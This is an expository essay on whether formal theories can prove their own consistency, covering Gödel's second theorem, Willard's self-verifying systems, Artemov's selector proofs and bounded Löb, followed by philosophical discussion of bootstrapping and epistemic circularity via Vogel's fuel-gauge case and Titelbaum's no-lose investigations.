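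The same mistake is possible in set theory. In *A proof that cannot be formalized in ZFC*, Marcin Mostowski (2007) objects to inferring "ZF plus Con(ZF) is consistent" from "ZF is consistent", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, the same inference fails for ZF plus "not Con(ZF)", which is consistent but becomes inconsistent when its own consistency statement is added.

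The Oxford University Press post suggests that if we believe T is consistent but are unsure whether it is true, it might be safer to add "not Con(T)" than Con(T), and that we might sometimes do better to believe that our scientific theories are inconsistent. The post ends by asking how this can be right. The suggestion is right only if safety means avoiding contradictions. If T is consistent, adding "not Con(T)" always makes the theory unsound, while adding Con(T) adds a truth and so keeps a sound T sound. In the example where T is sound with probability 0.85, the enlarged theory is also sound with probability 0.85 if the reader adds Con(T), but with probability 0 if she adds its negation. Someone who wants a theory to be right about the whole numbers, and not merely free of contradiction, should prefer adding Con(T).

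### If ZFC proved its own inconsistency

Nobody has found a proof of "not Con(ZFC)" in ZFC. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Suppose ZFC proves its own inconsistency* that finding one would not mean that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the number 17 does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, and ZFC proves that it does not. The same holds for every other number. A proof in ZFC that some number does code such a proof would by itself show only that ZFC is ω-inconsistent and false, as U is.

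Schwarz was not quite satisfied. The discovery would also show that ZFC plus Con(ZFC) is inconsistent, and he wondered whether that could be used against ZFC itself. When a reader asked how, he withdrew the suggestion, but he still saw no way to show the inference invalid without assuming that ZFC cannot prove its own inconsistency. The theory U seems to show that the inference is invalid as a general rule, at least for anyone who accepts that PA is consistent, because U is consistent and yet proves its own inconsistency. For ZFC in particular, nobody could show that the inference leads to a false conclusion without assuming that ZFC is consistent, because the conclusion is true if ZFC is inconsistent.

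In a 2009 exchange on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, Joe Shipman wrote that a ZFC proof of "ZFC is inconsistent" could be turned into a proof that ZFC is not sound. Friedman (2009), in *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC*, replied that finding such a proof would mean finding a contradiction in ZFC plus "there is an inaccessible cardinal". An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite number so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. ZFC plus the claim that one exists therefore proves Con(ZFC), and a ZFC proof of "ZFC is inconsistent" would contradict this. Friedman could not see how looking for unsoundness differed from looking for inconsistencies. In the same exchange, Timothy Chow gave a ZFC proof of "ZFC is inconsistent" as an example of evidence against ZFC's arithmetical soundness. Shipman (2009) answered that any such evidence is also evidence that there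 are no inaccessible cardinals and no standard model of ZFC.

Friedman's point is about where the search would take place. It doesn't undermine Schwarz's distinction, since a contradiction in the stronger theory need not be a contradiction in ZFC. But a mathematician who learned of the proof should still be much less confident that ZFC is consistent. One common reason for believing ZFC consistent is that its axioms are true, and the proof would remove that reason, because true axioms don't have false theorems. The only remaining evidence would be that past searches found no contradiction.

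She would also have to sort ZFC's theorems by form, because consistency without soundness guarantees the truth of only some of them. If an engineer using ZFC still thought it consistent, she could keep the theorem "the modelled pressure never passes the limit", but she would have to give up "sooner or later the controller closes the valve".

### What the result depends on

The theory must have enough arithmetic, and PA has more than enough. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) states that D1 to D3 already hold in the fragment of PA that restricts induction to formulas of the form "there is a number with a given checkable property", and, for standard codings, in a weaker theory, elementary arithmetic. Robinson's Q is too weak for the usual argument. The logician Georg Kreisel doubted that the second theorem makes sense for a theory this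 weak, because the theory's provability formula hardly expresses provability. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) rejects Kreisel's argument and treats the theorem for Q as a legitimate and technically hard question.

The axioms must also form a list that a machine can check, and the formula □ must meet the derivability conditions. A formula may pick out exactly the theorems of T and still fail one of these conditions. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) credits Andrzej Mostowski with an early example of such a formula for which the second theorem fails, and *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) lists several more.

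Even "T is consistent" can be translated into arithmetic in more than one way. Kurahashi distinguishes three versions: no sentence is provable along with its negation; a particular falsehood, such as 0 = 1, is not provable; and at least one sentence is not provable. Viewed from outside T, the three are equivalent. T itself proves that each of the first two implies the next, but it may not prove the reverse if the provability formula is unusual. D1 to D3 rule out a proof of either of the first two versions, but not of the third, which Gödel used in 1931. This is because D2 applies to one sentence at a time. It lets T prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, so is B" for each B separately, but ruling out a proof of the third version requires a single statement covering all B. With the standard formula, PA proves that single statement too, so the three versions are equivalent in PA and PA proves none of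 them.

A formula can meet the derivability conditions without expressing provability. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets an exercise on the formula "x codes a sentence", which meets D1, D2 and D3 trivially. If T is inconsistent, this formula is even true of exactly the codes of the sentences T proves, because T proves every sentence. Philosophers and logicians dispute whether a formula must meet the conditions to express provability. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) assumes that it must, and names Detlefsen as an opponent of this assumption.

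How much of the argument against self-proofs holds depends on how that dispute is resolved. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) accepts Gödel's theorem as a "flawless logical truth" about one formula, Con(PA), but denies that this formula expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency. It claims that PA can prove its own consistency in Hilbert's sense.

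## Consistent theories that do prove their own consistency

Some consistent theories prove their own consistency, which is possible because they do not meet the conditions of Gödel's second theorem. There is a decent case for taking such proofs seriously. Their conclusion is true, and people who use the theory can treat its consistency as an established result without moving to a stronger theory whose own consistency would be in doubt. A proof that uses only a modest part of the theory may also persuade someone who trusted that part but doubted the rest.

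A theory's proof of its own consistency can be correct and still be uninformative. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. The likelihood ratio of such a proof (its probability if the theory is consistent, divided by its probability if the theory is inconsistent) is therefore at most 1. Under Gödel's conditions the ratio is 0, because a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. Outside those conditions it can rise to 1, at which point the proof no longer counts against the theory. The proof can persuade readers only if they trust its premises on independent grounds.

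### "I am consistent" as an axiom

Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, calls a theory self-justifying if it proves its own consistency, under some reasonable definition of consistency, and is in fact consistent. The first requirement is easy to meet. Hartley Rogers noted that, by a theorem of Stephen Kleene, anyone can take a theory α whose axioms a machine can list and add this one:

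There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of α together with this sentence.

The enlarged theory has a one-line proof of its own consistency. If α is PA, the new axiom is Solovay's sentence φ, and PA with φ is inconsistent. Many much weaker theories also become inconsistent when such an axiom is added. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, reports that Kleene, Rogers and Robert Jeroslow noticed this danger, and that most logicians have hesitated to use such axioms because the result is usually inconsistent.

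The construction works on good and bad theories alike, so the one-line self-proof has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### What Willard's theories give up

Willard met the second requirement by weakening what the theory proves about addition and multiplication. His theories have a name for every whole number, but their basic functions never give a result larger than their largest input. These functions include subtraction (stopping at zero), division (rounding down), roots and logarithms. The theories can still express "x times y is z" using division, and they prove particular facts such as that 6 divided by 2 is 3. But they do not prove that multiplication is total, meaning that every pair of numbers has a product.

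Willard builds the theory IS(A) from a theory A that includes PA. IS(A) keeps addition as a total operation and proves every theorem of A of the form "all numbers have this checkable property", once we rewrite the theorem with subtraction and division. Its last axiom states that there is no semantic tableau proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of IS(A). To prove a sentence by a tableau, we negate it, then break the negation and the axioms into parts until every branch contains both a sentence and its negation. The method has no modus ponens, so the result of one proof cannot be used as a step in another.

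A second theory, ISREF(A), covers ordinary proofs with modus ponens, which logicians call Hilbert proofs. Its arithmetic is weaker than the first theory's, with no axiom that any two numbers have a sum, or even that every number has a successor.

IS(A) cannot be strengthened much. Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay showed that no consistent theory with the usual laws of addition and multiplication and the axiom that every number has a successor can prove its own consistency for Hilbert proofs. Willard showed that no natural theory in which multiplication is total can prove its own consistency even for tableau proofs. IS(A) therefore gives no guarantee about the kind of proof that mathematicians write.

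### How Willard shows that they are consistent

An argument from outside ISREF(A) shows that it is consistent and explains why successor had to be dropped. ISREF(A) has one self-trust axiom for each sentence Ψ, which in effect states that if Ψ has a Hilbert proof that names no number above i, then Ψ is true when its quantifiers range only over the numbers from 0 to i. When Ψ is 0 = 1, the axiom implies that ISREF(A) is consistent.

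Suppose that A is consistent and ISREF(A) is not.

1. The axioms other than the self-trust axioms are true of the whole numbers, so some self-trust axiom is false. Choose the smallest i for which some proof p names no number above i and proves a sentence Ψ that is false among the numbers from 0 to i.
2. Consider a small world that contains only those numbers. Ψ is false in it, so at least one axiom used in p is false in it too.
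3. That axiom must be a self-trust axiom. The others are general claims about functions that never exceed their inputs, so if they hold for all numbers they also hold in the small world.
4. Willard words the self-trust axioms so that one of them can fail in this world only because of a still smaller world, from 0 to some j below i. But i was the smallest number for which this happens, so ISREF(A) is consistent.

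The third step would fail if the theory had an axiom that every number has a successor, because i has no successor in the small world. Willard points out that adding this axiom would make the theory inconsistent, even if we reduced the self-trust axioms to just a statement of consistency.

The argument assumes that A is consistent. Willard accordingly says that the consistency of IS(PA) is as certain as that of PA, and a reader who accepts this gets her confidence from PA and Willard's reasoning; the self-proof adds nothing to it. If A is inconsistent, some number codes a proof in A of 0 = 1. IS(A) has a name for that number, and a calculation confirms what it codes. IS(A) also has an axiom that if such a number exists, then 0 = 1. So IS(A) proves 0 = 1, and it still contains the axiom that it is consistent. Every theory IS(A) has the self-proof, whether or not A is consistent, so the self-proof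 has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence for consistency.

Even these theories cannot prove the whole soundness schema. Willard shows that a consistent theory with PA's general theorems about subtraction and division cannot prove the schema even when it is restricted to general sentences, those of the form "for all numbers, ...". His theories instead prove that if such a sentence Ψ is provable, it holds for all numbers up to x, provided x is not too close to the top of whatever range of numbers exists. A user who proved that the modelled pressure never passes the limit could conclude only that it stays within the limit up to step x.

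Willard asks how people find the energy and desire to think if no strong theory can assume its own consistency, and he reads his axiom as a formal model of an instinctive faith in one's own consistency. As a model of faith it is reasonable, since it shows that a reasoner with weak enough arithmetic can assume its own consistency without contradiction, but it gives no reason to share the assumption.

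### A self-proof without a special axiom

*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) gives an example in which the self-proof is a real derivation. Pakhomov starts from a set theory called H. Its axioms make sets with the same members identical, make any definable part of a set a set, and define a function that assigns each set a level in a hierarchy. H<ω adds, for each whole number n, an axiom that n exists, but it cannot prove that every number has a successor. Both H and H<ω prove their own consistency for Hilbert proofs.

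The consistency proof works because any proof in H<ω uses only finitely many axioms, and those axioms are all true in some finite collection of sets, so they cannot lead to a contradiction. For a proof with code p, the size of this collection can reach a tower of powers of 2 about p levels high.

This comes closer to evidence than anything in Willard's systems, since H proves the consistency of a theory with more axioms than H has. But trusting the axioms of H isn't enough to make the proof persuasive, because they are also true in a universe whose only member is the empty set. In that universe, "no number codes a contradiction" is true because 0 is the only number. A reader who doubts the added axioms has to believe that H is true of all the finite sets before the proof can persuade her, and then she can see that the added axioms are true of them as well. This argument about finite sets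 is convincing, but she can follow it in ordinary arithmetic without learning what H<ω proves about itself.

### Consistency sentences that are easy to prove

PA can prove some sentences that look like statements of its own consistency. Pakhomov credits an early example to Solomon Feferman, who published it in 1960. Write the axioms of a theory T in a list, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on. Call Aₙ approved if no contradiction follows from the axioms A₀ to Aₙ. The approved axioms are the largest consistent initial segment of the list. PA proves that no contradiction follows from them:

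1. Suppose a contradiction did follow. Its proof uses finitely many approved axioms. Let Aₙ be the one furthest down the list.
2. Since Aₙ is approved, no contradiction follows from A₀ to Aₙ.
3. Every axiom in the proof lies between A₀ and Aₙ, so the proof cannot exist.

If PA is consistent, all its axioms are approved, and the sentence is about exactly the right set of axioms. But the argument does not depend on what the axioms are. If 0 = 1 is in place 1,000 of the list, the approved axioms stop before that place, and the inconsistent theory still proves, correctly, that they are consistent. The sentence is true for every theory, so its likelihood ratio is 1. To infer the consistency of T from it, a reader would have to know that every axiom is approved, which is Con(T) again. The second theorem does not apply because a machine cannot check whether an axiom is approved, since that would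 require searching through infinitely many proofs.

J. Barkley Rosser's redefinition of proof has a similar effect. A number is a Rosser proof of A if it codes a proof of A and no smaller number codes a proof of "not A". Let k be the code of some proof in T of "not 0 = 1". Then any Rosser proof of 0 = 1 must be smaller than k, and T can show there is none by checking those numbers. The Rosser version of consistency is therefore true even of an inconsistent theory, provided its first proof of 0 = 1 comes after k. It rules out only proofs of 0 = 1 coded by numbers below k, which the reader could in principle check herself.

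### Consistency as an endless series

Sergei Artemov, who wrote *Provability of Consistency*, keeps PA as it is and rejects Con(PA) as a translation of Hilbert's idea. In Hilbert's hands, as Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, reads him, consistency was an endless series of claims: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. PA proves each claim in the series but not the single sentence Con(PA). Artemov counts the series as proved if there is a selector, a function s that computes a proof of each claim, and a proof in PA that the selector always works:

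for all x, s(x) codes a proof in PA of "x does not code a proof in PA of 0 = 1"

This is Weaver's sentence with a function in place of "there is a proof". The two cases in the argument for Weaver's sentence give one such function, which returns a calculation if x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 and relies on explosion if it does. Artemov rejects this selector as a fake and offers another, which works on any derivation D in PA:

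1. Join all the formulas in D with "and" to make one sentence, D*.
2. PA cannot define truth for all sentences, but for each n it can define truth for sentences whose complexity is at most n. Choose n large enough for D*. PA proves "if D*, then D* is true".
3. PA proves D*, because D already proves each of its parts.
4. PA therefore proves that D* is true.
5. PA also proves that 0 = 1 is not true.
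6. PA therefore proves that 0 = 1 does not occur in D.

In a 2019 mailing-list discussion also titled *Provability of Consistency*, Richard Kimberly Heck objected that the argument needs different definitions of truth for different proofs, so it is only a schema for proofs and does not go through in PA as stated. Heck added that the argument is not new, since logicians already knew that PA proves the consistency of each of its fragments with restricted induction. The technical objection fails because the proof that the selector works only has to mention the truth definitions by their codes. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, notes that a theory much weaker than PA can carry out the check. The complaint about novelty is stronger, and Chow (2019), in *Forward*, also thought that this kind of result "has been known for a long time".

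*Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, another message on the mailing list, grants that Artemov asks for more than a separate proof of each claim. For example, PA can confirm by calculation each case of the theorem that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, but it does not follow that PA proves that it can confirm them all. The message still calls Artemov's notion of consistency very weak and compares it to Rosser's.

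Gadsby, who takes no side on the philosophy, proves the result that seems to me decisive.

A theory T proves the consistency of a theory W by selector exactly when T proves the conditional "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". If W is a different theory, this can be useful, because a reader who trusts the arithmetic behind the conditional should be at least as confident in W's consistency as in T's. If W is T itself, the conditional is "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is a theorem for any T.

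An inconsistent theory also passes Artemov's test, even without the fake selector. Artemov extends his six steps to every theory in the language of arithmetic that includes PA. One such theory is PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. If D is the one-line proof of 0 = 1, then D* is 0 = 1, which the theory proves. The theory therefore proves that 0 = 1 is true, and PA already proves that it is not. Together these imply that 0 = 1 does not occur in D, even though it is D's only line.

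Artemov answers this kind of objection by requiring an informal mathematical proof of consistency as well as its formal version. He is right that the informal proof fails for an inconsistent theory, since it relies on the truth of the axioms. But the reader's confidence then comes from believing the axioms, and the formal version only confirms that the proof used no others. Artemov writes that the value of such a proof "depends on how much trust we invest into T itself".

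Artemov also claims that his result closes a gap in formal verification, because users of PA no longer need to assume its consistency before relying on a general theorem. Another participant in *Provability of Consistency* disputed this. Hilbert wanted a proof of "every number has this checkable property" to establish that the claim is true. The usual argument supposes that some unspecified number is an exception and derives a contradiction in PA. That step needs a single general statement of consistency, which the series does not supply. Artemov concludes that no logical barrier prevents AI systems from verifying themselves, but a system that reasoned from contradictory axioms could produce the same verification.

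### Arithmetic without explosion

A paraconsistent logic is one without explosion. A theory that uses such a logic can be inconsistent without being trivial, that is, without proving every sentence. It may then prove the true statement that it is not trivial.

The philosopher Graham Priest has studied theories like that of the five-hour clock, on which 5 falls on the same mark as 0. An equation counts as true if its two sides fall on the same mark. It counts as false if two different numbers fall on the marks of its two sides. Because every mark carries more than one number, every equation is false, and some are also true. "Not A" is true when A is false, "A or B" is true when either side is, and the quantifiers range over the five marks. The theorems of the clock theory are all the true sentences, including those that are also false.

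This theory proves every truth of ordinary arithmetic. It also proves both 0 = 5 and "not 0 = 5", but it does not prove 0 = 1, because 0 and 1 fall on different marks. The four-line derivation of explosion fails at its last step, which infers 0 = 1 from "0 = 5 or 0 = 1" and "not 0 = 5". Both premises are true, but the conclusion is not.

A program can decide whether a sentence is a theorem of the clock theory by working through the five marks, so arithmetic has a formula P(x) for "x codes a theorem of the clock theory". Under the coding used earlier, 0 = 1 has the code 13,230. "Not P(13,230)" is true in ordinary arithmetic, so the clock theory proves it. The theory thus correctly proves that it is not trivial.

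The clock theory also proves the opposite. The code of 0 = 0 is 270, and since 0 = 0 is a theorem, so is P(270). Because 270 and 13,230 are both multiples of 5, they fall on the same mark, so P(13,230) is a theorem as well. Each mark also has some number that does not code a theorem, such as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 13,230. The theory therefore proves "for all x, not P(x)", which means that it has no theorems. It follows that no sentence and its negation are both theorems, and the clock theory proves this too, although it is inconsistent.

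A larger clock avoids some of these collisions, but under any logic, a theory's proof of its own non-triviality is not evidence in its favour. A trivial theory proves every sentence by definition, whether or not its logic has explosion, so the likelihood ratio is still at most 1.

For consistency, as opposed to non-triviality, the ratio could now exceed 1, because an inconsistent theory is no longer certain to prove itself consistent. If 60 per cent of the consistent theories and 40 per cent of the inconsistent ones had a self-proof, the ratio would be 1.5, and a reader who gave the theory a 0.9 probability of being consistent would raise it to about 0.93. She would need some reason to believe figures like these, and the clock theory is a reason not to assume them.

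A proof from outside a paraconsistent arithmetic gives a better reason to trust it than the theory's proof of its own consistency. In the 1970s the logician Robert Meyer took PA's axioms, replaced classical logic with a relevance logic, and used a small finite model to show that the resulting theory does not prove 0 = 1. His reasoning was elementary enough that Hilbert would have accepted it. Meyer and Harvey Friedman later found that the theory cannot prove some theorems of ordinary PA.

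### Ruling out short contradictions

Con(T) rules out contradictions of every length, but nobody will write down a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. In practice it might be enough to know that no proof of 0 = 1 in T has n symbols or fewer. If that is true, T has a proof of it that checks every string of up to n symbols. With an alphabet of 20 symbols and n = 1,000, there are roughly 10¹³⁰¹ such strings.

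Pudlák showed in the 1980s that much shorter proofs exist. For a consistent theory T like PA, the shortest has length at most a polynomial in n and, by a finite version of Gödel's argument, at least some fixed power of n. Let G be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "no proof of G has n symbols or fewer".

1. If G had such a short proof, T could check it and so prove that G is false. The check takes some power of n symbols, say n³, so T would contain a contradiction of about that length.
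2. T can carry out this reasoning itself. A proof that T has no contradiction of about n³ symbols therefore gives a proof of G that is only slightly longer.
3. If T is consistent, every proof of G has more than n symbols. So a proof that rules out contradictions of n³ symbols cannot be much shorter than n.

For one particular system of proof rules, Pudlák later raised the lower bound to nearly n itself.

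These bounds help settle an exchange on an online forum. One participant argued that Gödel's theorem allows a finite kind of self-trust, such as a theory that proves in n symbols that it has no contradiction of up to n² symbols, and that this suits real problems better than proving Con(T). The other replied that every inconsistent theory has, for some n, a proof shorter than n that it has no contradiction of up to n symbols, while only some consistent theories do. On this view, such a proof is Bayesian evidence of inconsistency.

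The first participant was right that finite self-proofs exist, but the example was too ambitious. Under Pudlák's sharper bound, a consistent theory needs more than n symbols to rule out contradictions of up to n² symbols, once n is large. This bound doesn't apply to an inconsistent theory, which can prove anything from a contradiction. If its shortest contradiction has a million symbols, a slightly longer proof can conclude that it has no contradiction of up to 10¹² symbols. A proof that short would therefore count against the theory almost as heavily as a proof of Con(T).

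Every theory of this strength, consistent or not, has proofs of a more ordinary length for every n, so the ratio is 1 and these proofs do not lower a reader's confidence. The second participant's conclusion holds only for proofs so short that some consistent theories lack them. The existence of the proof never raises a reader's confidence, whatever its length.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

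A limit on proof length does not always avoid Löb's theorem either. For a fixed number k and a fixed sentence A, T can prove "if A has a proof of at most k symbols, then A". The argument goes through every proof of that length. If one of them proves A, then A is a theorem, and if none does, the "if" part is false. Löb's theorem can still apply when a single proof has to cover every k.

Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) holds. Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

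Let p(k) be the statement "controller k is safe", for an infinite series of controller designs. An engineer might want T to prove a general guarantee that, for every k, if there is a proof of at most f(k) symbols that controller k is safe, then controller k is safe. If T proved this, it would also prove that every controller above the threshold is safe. If some of those controllers are unsafe, a sound theory cannot prove the general guarantee, although it can still prove the guarantee for each k separately.

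Critch's own example is a pair of programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program can read the other's code. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. For large k, both programs find the proof and cooperate, although it looks as if each would wait for the other and both would defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the problem without hints got it wrong at first.

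In this case "if there is a short proof of cooperation, there is cooperation" is true because the programs cooperate when they find such a proof. A proof of Con(T) can't make T consistent in this way, since nothing anyone does with it can remove a contradiction from T. The programs still depend on T being consistent, because if T had a contradiction short enough for the search to find, each program would also cooperate with an opponent that always defects.

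## Whether any source of belief can vouch for itself

Fuel gauges, witnesses and human eyesight do not prove theorems, so neither explosion nor Gödel's theorem applies to them. People still rely on them, and often have little besides a source's own output to judge its reliability by. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought such a judgement would be worthless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that he compared using reason to show that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest, since the man would say yes either way.

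Reid is right about liars, but sources can be unreliable in other ways. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, imagines an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. A visitor called Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight, and the islander says yes. Barnett holds that this answer cannot justify Raymond in believing him, but it is slight evidence that he is a knight. If Raymond first gives each type a probability of one third, the "yes" raises the probability of a knight to 1/(1 + 1 + 0.5), or 0.4, because knights and knaves always say yes and fools say yes half the time. A "no" would have lowered it to 0, since only a fool could give that answer. On an island without fools, everyone would say yes, so the answer would not be evidence either way.

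Raymond would do better to ask whether 1 + 1 = 2, because he already knows the answer. Knights would say yes, knaves would say no, and fools would say yes half the time, so a "yes" would raise the probability that the speaker is a knight to 0.67.

### The driver and her fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a less direct way of using a source to check itself. His example, as Titelbaum sets it out in *Tell Me You Love Me*, is a driver called Roxanne who has never found out whether her fuel gauge works. In fact it does. Each day she looks at it and reasons as follows:

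1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So today the reading matches the contents of the tank.

On other days the gauge reads "half" or "a quarter", and the third line is always the same. After many days she concludes that the reading always matches the fuel level and that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping.

He meant it as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so her belief about the reading is justified. The gauge is reliable too, so her belief about the tank is justified, although she has no reason to trust the gauge. The third line follows from the other two, and the conclusion follows from a long record by ordinary induction. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she has learned the gauge works. Titelbaum adds that induction is not to blame, because Roxanne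 could reach the same conclusion from a single reading if she knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong.

Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.5 that the gauge is accurate, and that a broken gauge would show the right one of four levels one day in four. Before she looks, the probability that today's reading will be right is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.625. If all four levels are equally likely, it is still 0.625 after she looks. After ten days she has ten entries marked "match", but she would have written the same entries with a broken gauge, so the probability that the gauge is accurate is still 0.5.

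One match between the gauge and a dipstick would raise the probability that the gauge works to 0.8, and ten matches would raise the odds to about a million to one. A single mismatch would show that the gauge was broken.

Real drivers can often spot a broken gauge without a dipstick, since a needle that still pointed to "full" after 300 miles would look suspicious. Titelbaum rules this out by supposing that Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds fuel each day, so she can't judge the gauge from the pattern of its readings. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, argues that reliabilists can use Bayesian tools to handle bootstrapping. The calculation above suggests why they might want to, but it depends on what Roxanne has reason to think about the gauge, while under simple reliabilism, all that matters is whether the gauge works.

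### When there is no dipstick

Some sources of belief cannot be checked independently. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could confirm that sense perception is reliable. Suppose a friend believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. You can go and look, but that relies on sense perception. You can set up a camera, but someone has to look at the photograph. You can argue that perception must be reliable because it lets people predict and control events, but people find out whether a prediction came true by looking.

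Alston considers an argument from a track record, in which someone takes a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97 per cent of them were true, and concludes that sense perception is reliable. The conclusion is not among the premises, so the argument is not circular in the usual sense. But anyone who accepts the premises is already relying in practice on sense perception being reliable. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, and suggests that it also affects any argument for the reliability of memory, introspection or reasoning.

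Alston nevertheless holds that the argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her if it looks that way and she has no strong reason to think otherwise. She does not first have to be justified in believing that her senses are reliable. Her perceptual premises are then justified, and she can infer the conclusion from them. Alston thinks that demanding a prior justification would start a regress, because whatever supplied that justification would need one too.

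Alston accepts that such an argument cannot rationally persuade someone who truly doubts her senses, since she would doubt the premises too. He thinks it can still help someone who has always relied on her senses and wonders whether she has good reason to. He was less satisfied in later work, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because a crystal ball's track record can also show that gazing into it is reliable, if it is. Anyone who wants to know which sources deserve trust therefore needs a test that an unreliable source can fail.

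### Knowledge that comes too easily

The philosopher Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. *Davies on Easy Knowledge* (McBride 2014) discusses one of his examples, which needs no track record. Cohen's son wants a red table and worries that the one in the shop may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen could answer that the table is red, and therefore not white under red lights. The inference is valid, but it should not reassure the boy, because a white table under red lights would have looked just the same.

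An obvious remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this threatens to make all knowledge impossible. To learn that a source is reliable, a person has to know that some of its output is true. If she learns that from another source, she must first know that the other source is reliable, and so on. She has only finitely many sources, so she must eventually return to one she has already used. James Van Cleve concludes that philosophers must choose between easy knowledge and scepticism, and he accepts easy knowledge. He also argues that the problem remains even if a person comes to know everything at once when her beliefs fit together well enough, since Roxanne could still follow the same steps.

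Another remedy is to let Roxanne trust the gauge about the fuel but forbid her to draw conclusions about the gauge. Barnett points out that she would then be justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and would see that together these imply that the gauge is right today, yet she would have to remain undecided about whether it is right. Barnett rejects this and defends, with qualifications, the view that there is nothing special about using a doubtful source to evaluate itself. On that view, if Roxanne has no prior reason to trust the gauge, she is not justified in trusting it about the fuel either.

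The calculation for Roxanne supports Barnett's view of the gauge. The probability that the tank was full never exceeded the probability that the reading was right, which she had before she looked. A driver who knows that most gauges work can start with a higher probability, and can then reasonably believe both that the tank is full and that the gauge is right, although she doesn't learn the second from the first. But nobody has similar knowledge about "most senses" from which to take a starting probability for the senses as a whole, so the threat of scepticism remains.

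### Inquiries that cannot go against the hypothesis

Titelbaum thinks that circularity alone doesn't explain what is wrong with bootstrapping, because some reliance on past perception seems harmless. His diagnosis is that Roxanne's inquiry could not have come out against the gauge. He calls an inquiry into a claim a "no-lose investigation" if, before it starts:

1. the person is not justified in believing the claim;
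2. she knows that she will not be justified in believing the claim's negation when the inquiry ends;
3. she knows that if the claim is true, she will be justified in believing it when the inquiry ends.

Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows such an inquiry, except in special cases such as memory loss. He gives the example of a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, telling true ones if the rumour is true and inventing convincing ones if it is not. The king knows that Giacomo will obey. The stories Giacomo tells happen to be true, but it would be absurd for the king to treat them as confirmation of the rumour.

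Vogel had considered this kind of diagnosis and offered a counterexample. When someone checks whether she is conscious, the answer can only be yes, yet she knows that she is conscious. Titelbaum replies that the case doesn't meet his first condition, because whenever she is able to make the check, she is already justified in believing that she is conscious.

A test can raise a person's probability for a claim only if some possible result would lower it. This follows from probability theory, because her probability before the test must equal the average of the probabilities she could have afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. Raymond expected a "yes" with probability 5/6 and a "no" with probability 1/6. His probability for the claim would be 0.4 after a "yes" and 0 after a "no", and the weighted average is one third, which is where he started.

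This rule assumes that she can tell the possible results apart, and reliabilists can deny that she always can. On their view, Roxanne gains justification if and only if her gauge works, even though she can't tell which case she is in. Titelbaum proves that a no-lose inquiry depends on this inability. Suppose Roxanne could always tell when she lacked justification. She knows on Monday that if the gauge is reliable, she will be justified in believing so by Friday. If she noticed on Friday that she was not justified, she could infer that the gauge was unreliable. But she also knows on Monday that nothing will justify that conclusion. So she can work out on Monday that by Friday she will be justified in believing that the gauge is reliable. She is then already justified on Monday, contrary to the first condition.

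A theory can avoid no-lose inquiries by holding that people always notice when they lack justification. Titelbaum lists three other ways out: deny that anyone is ever justified in believing anything, deny that people are justified in believing whatever their justified beliefs imply, or allow people some trust in their sources at the outset. A reliabilist who accepts none of these has to accept that the king can learn from Giacomo.

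### The case for tolerating some circularity

Titelbaum concedes that one might accept bootstrapping if it were the only alternative to scepticism, as Van Cleve argues it is. He is much less willing to accept no-lose inquiries. Van Cleve's defenders could answer that a philosophical principle about inquiry is less certain than the fact that people know things by looking. But that fact shows only that people can learn about trees and goldfinches without first checking their eyes. It is compatible with their learning nothing about their eyes from a check that would have given the same result whatever their eyes were like.

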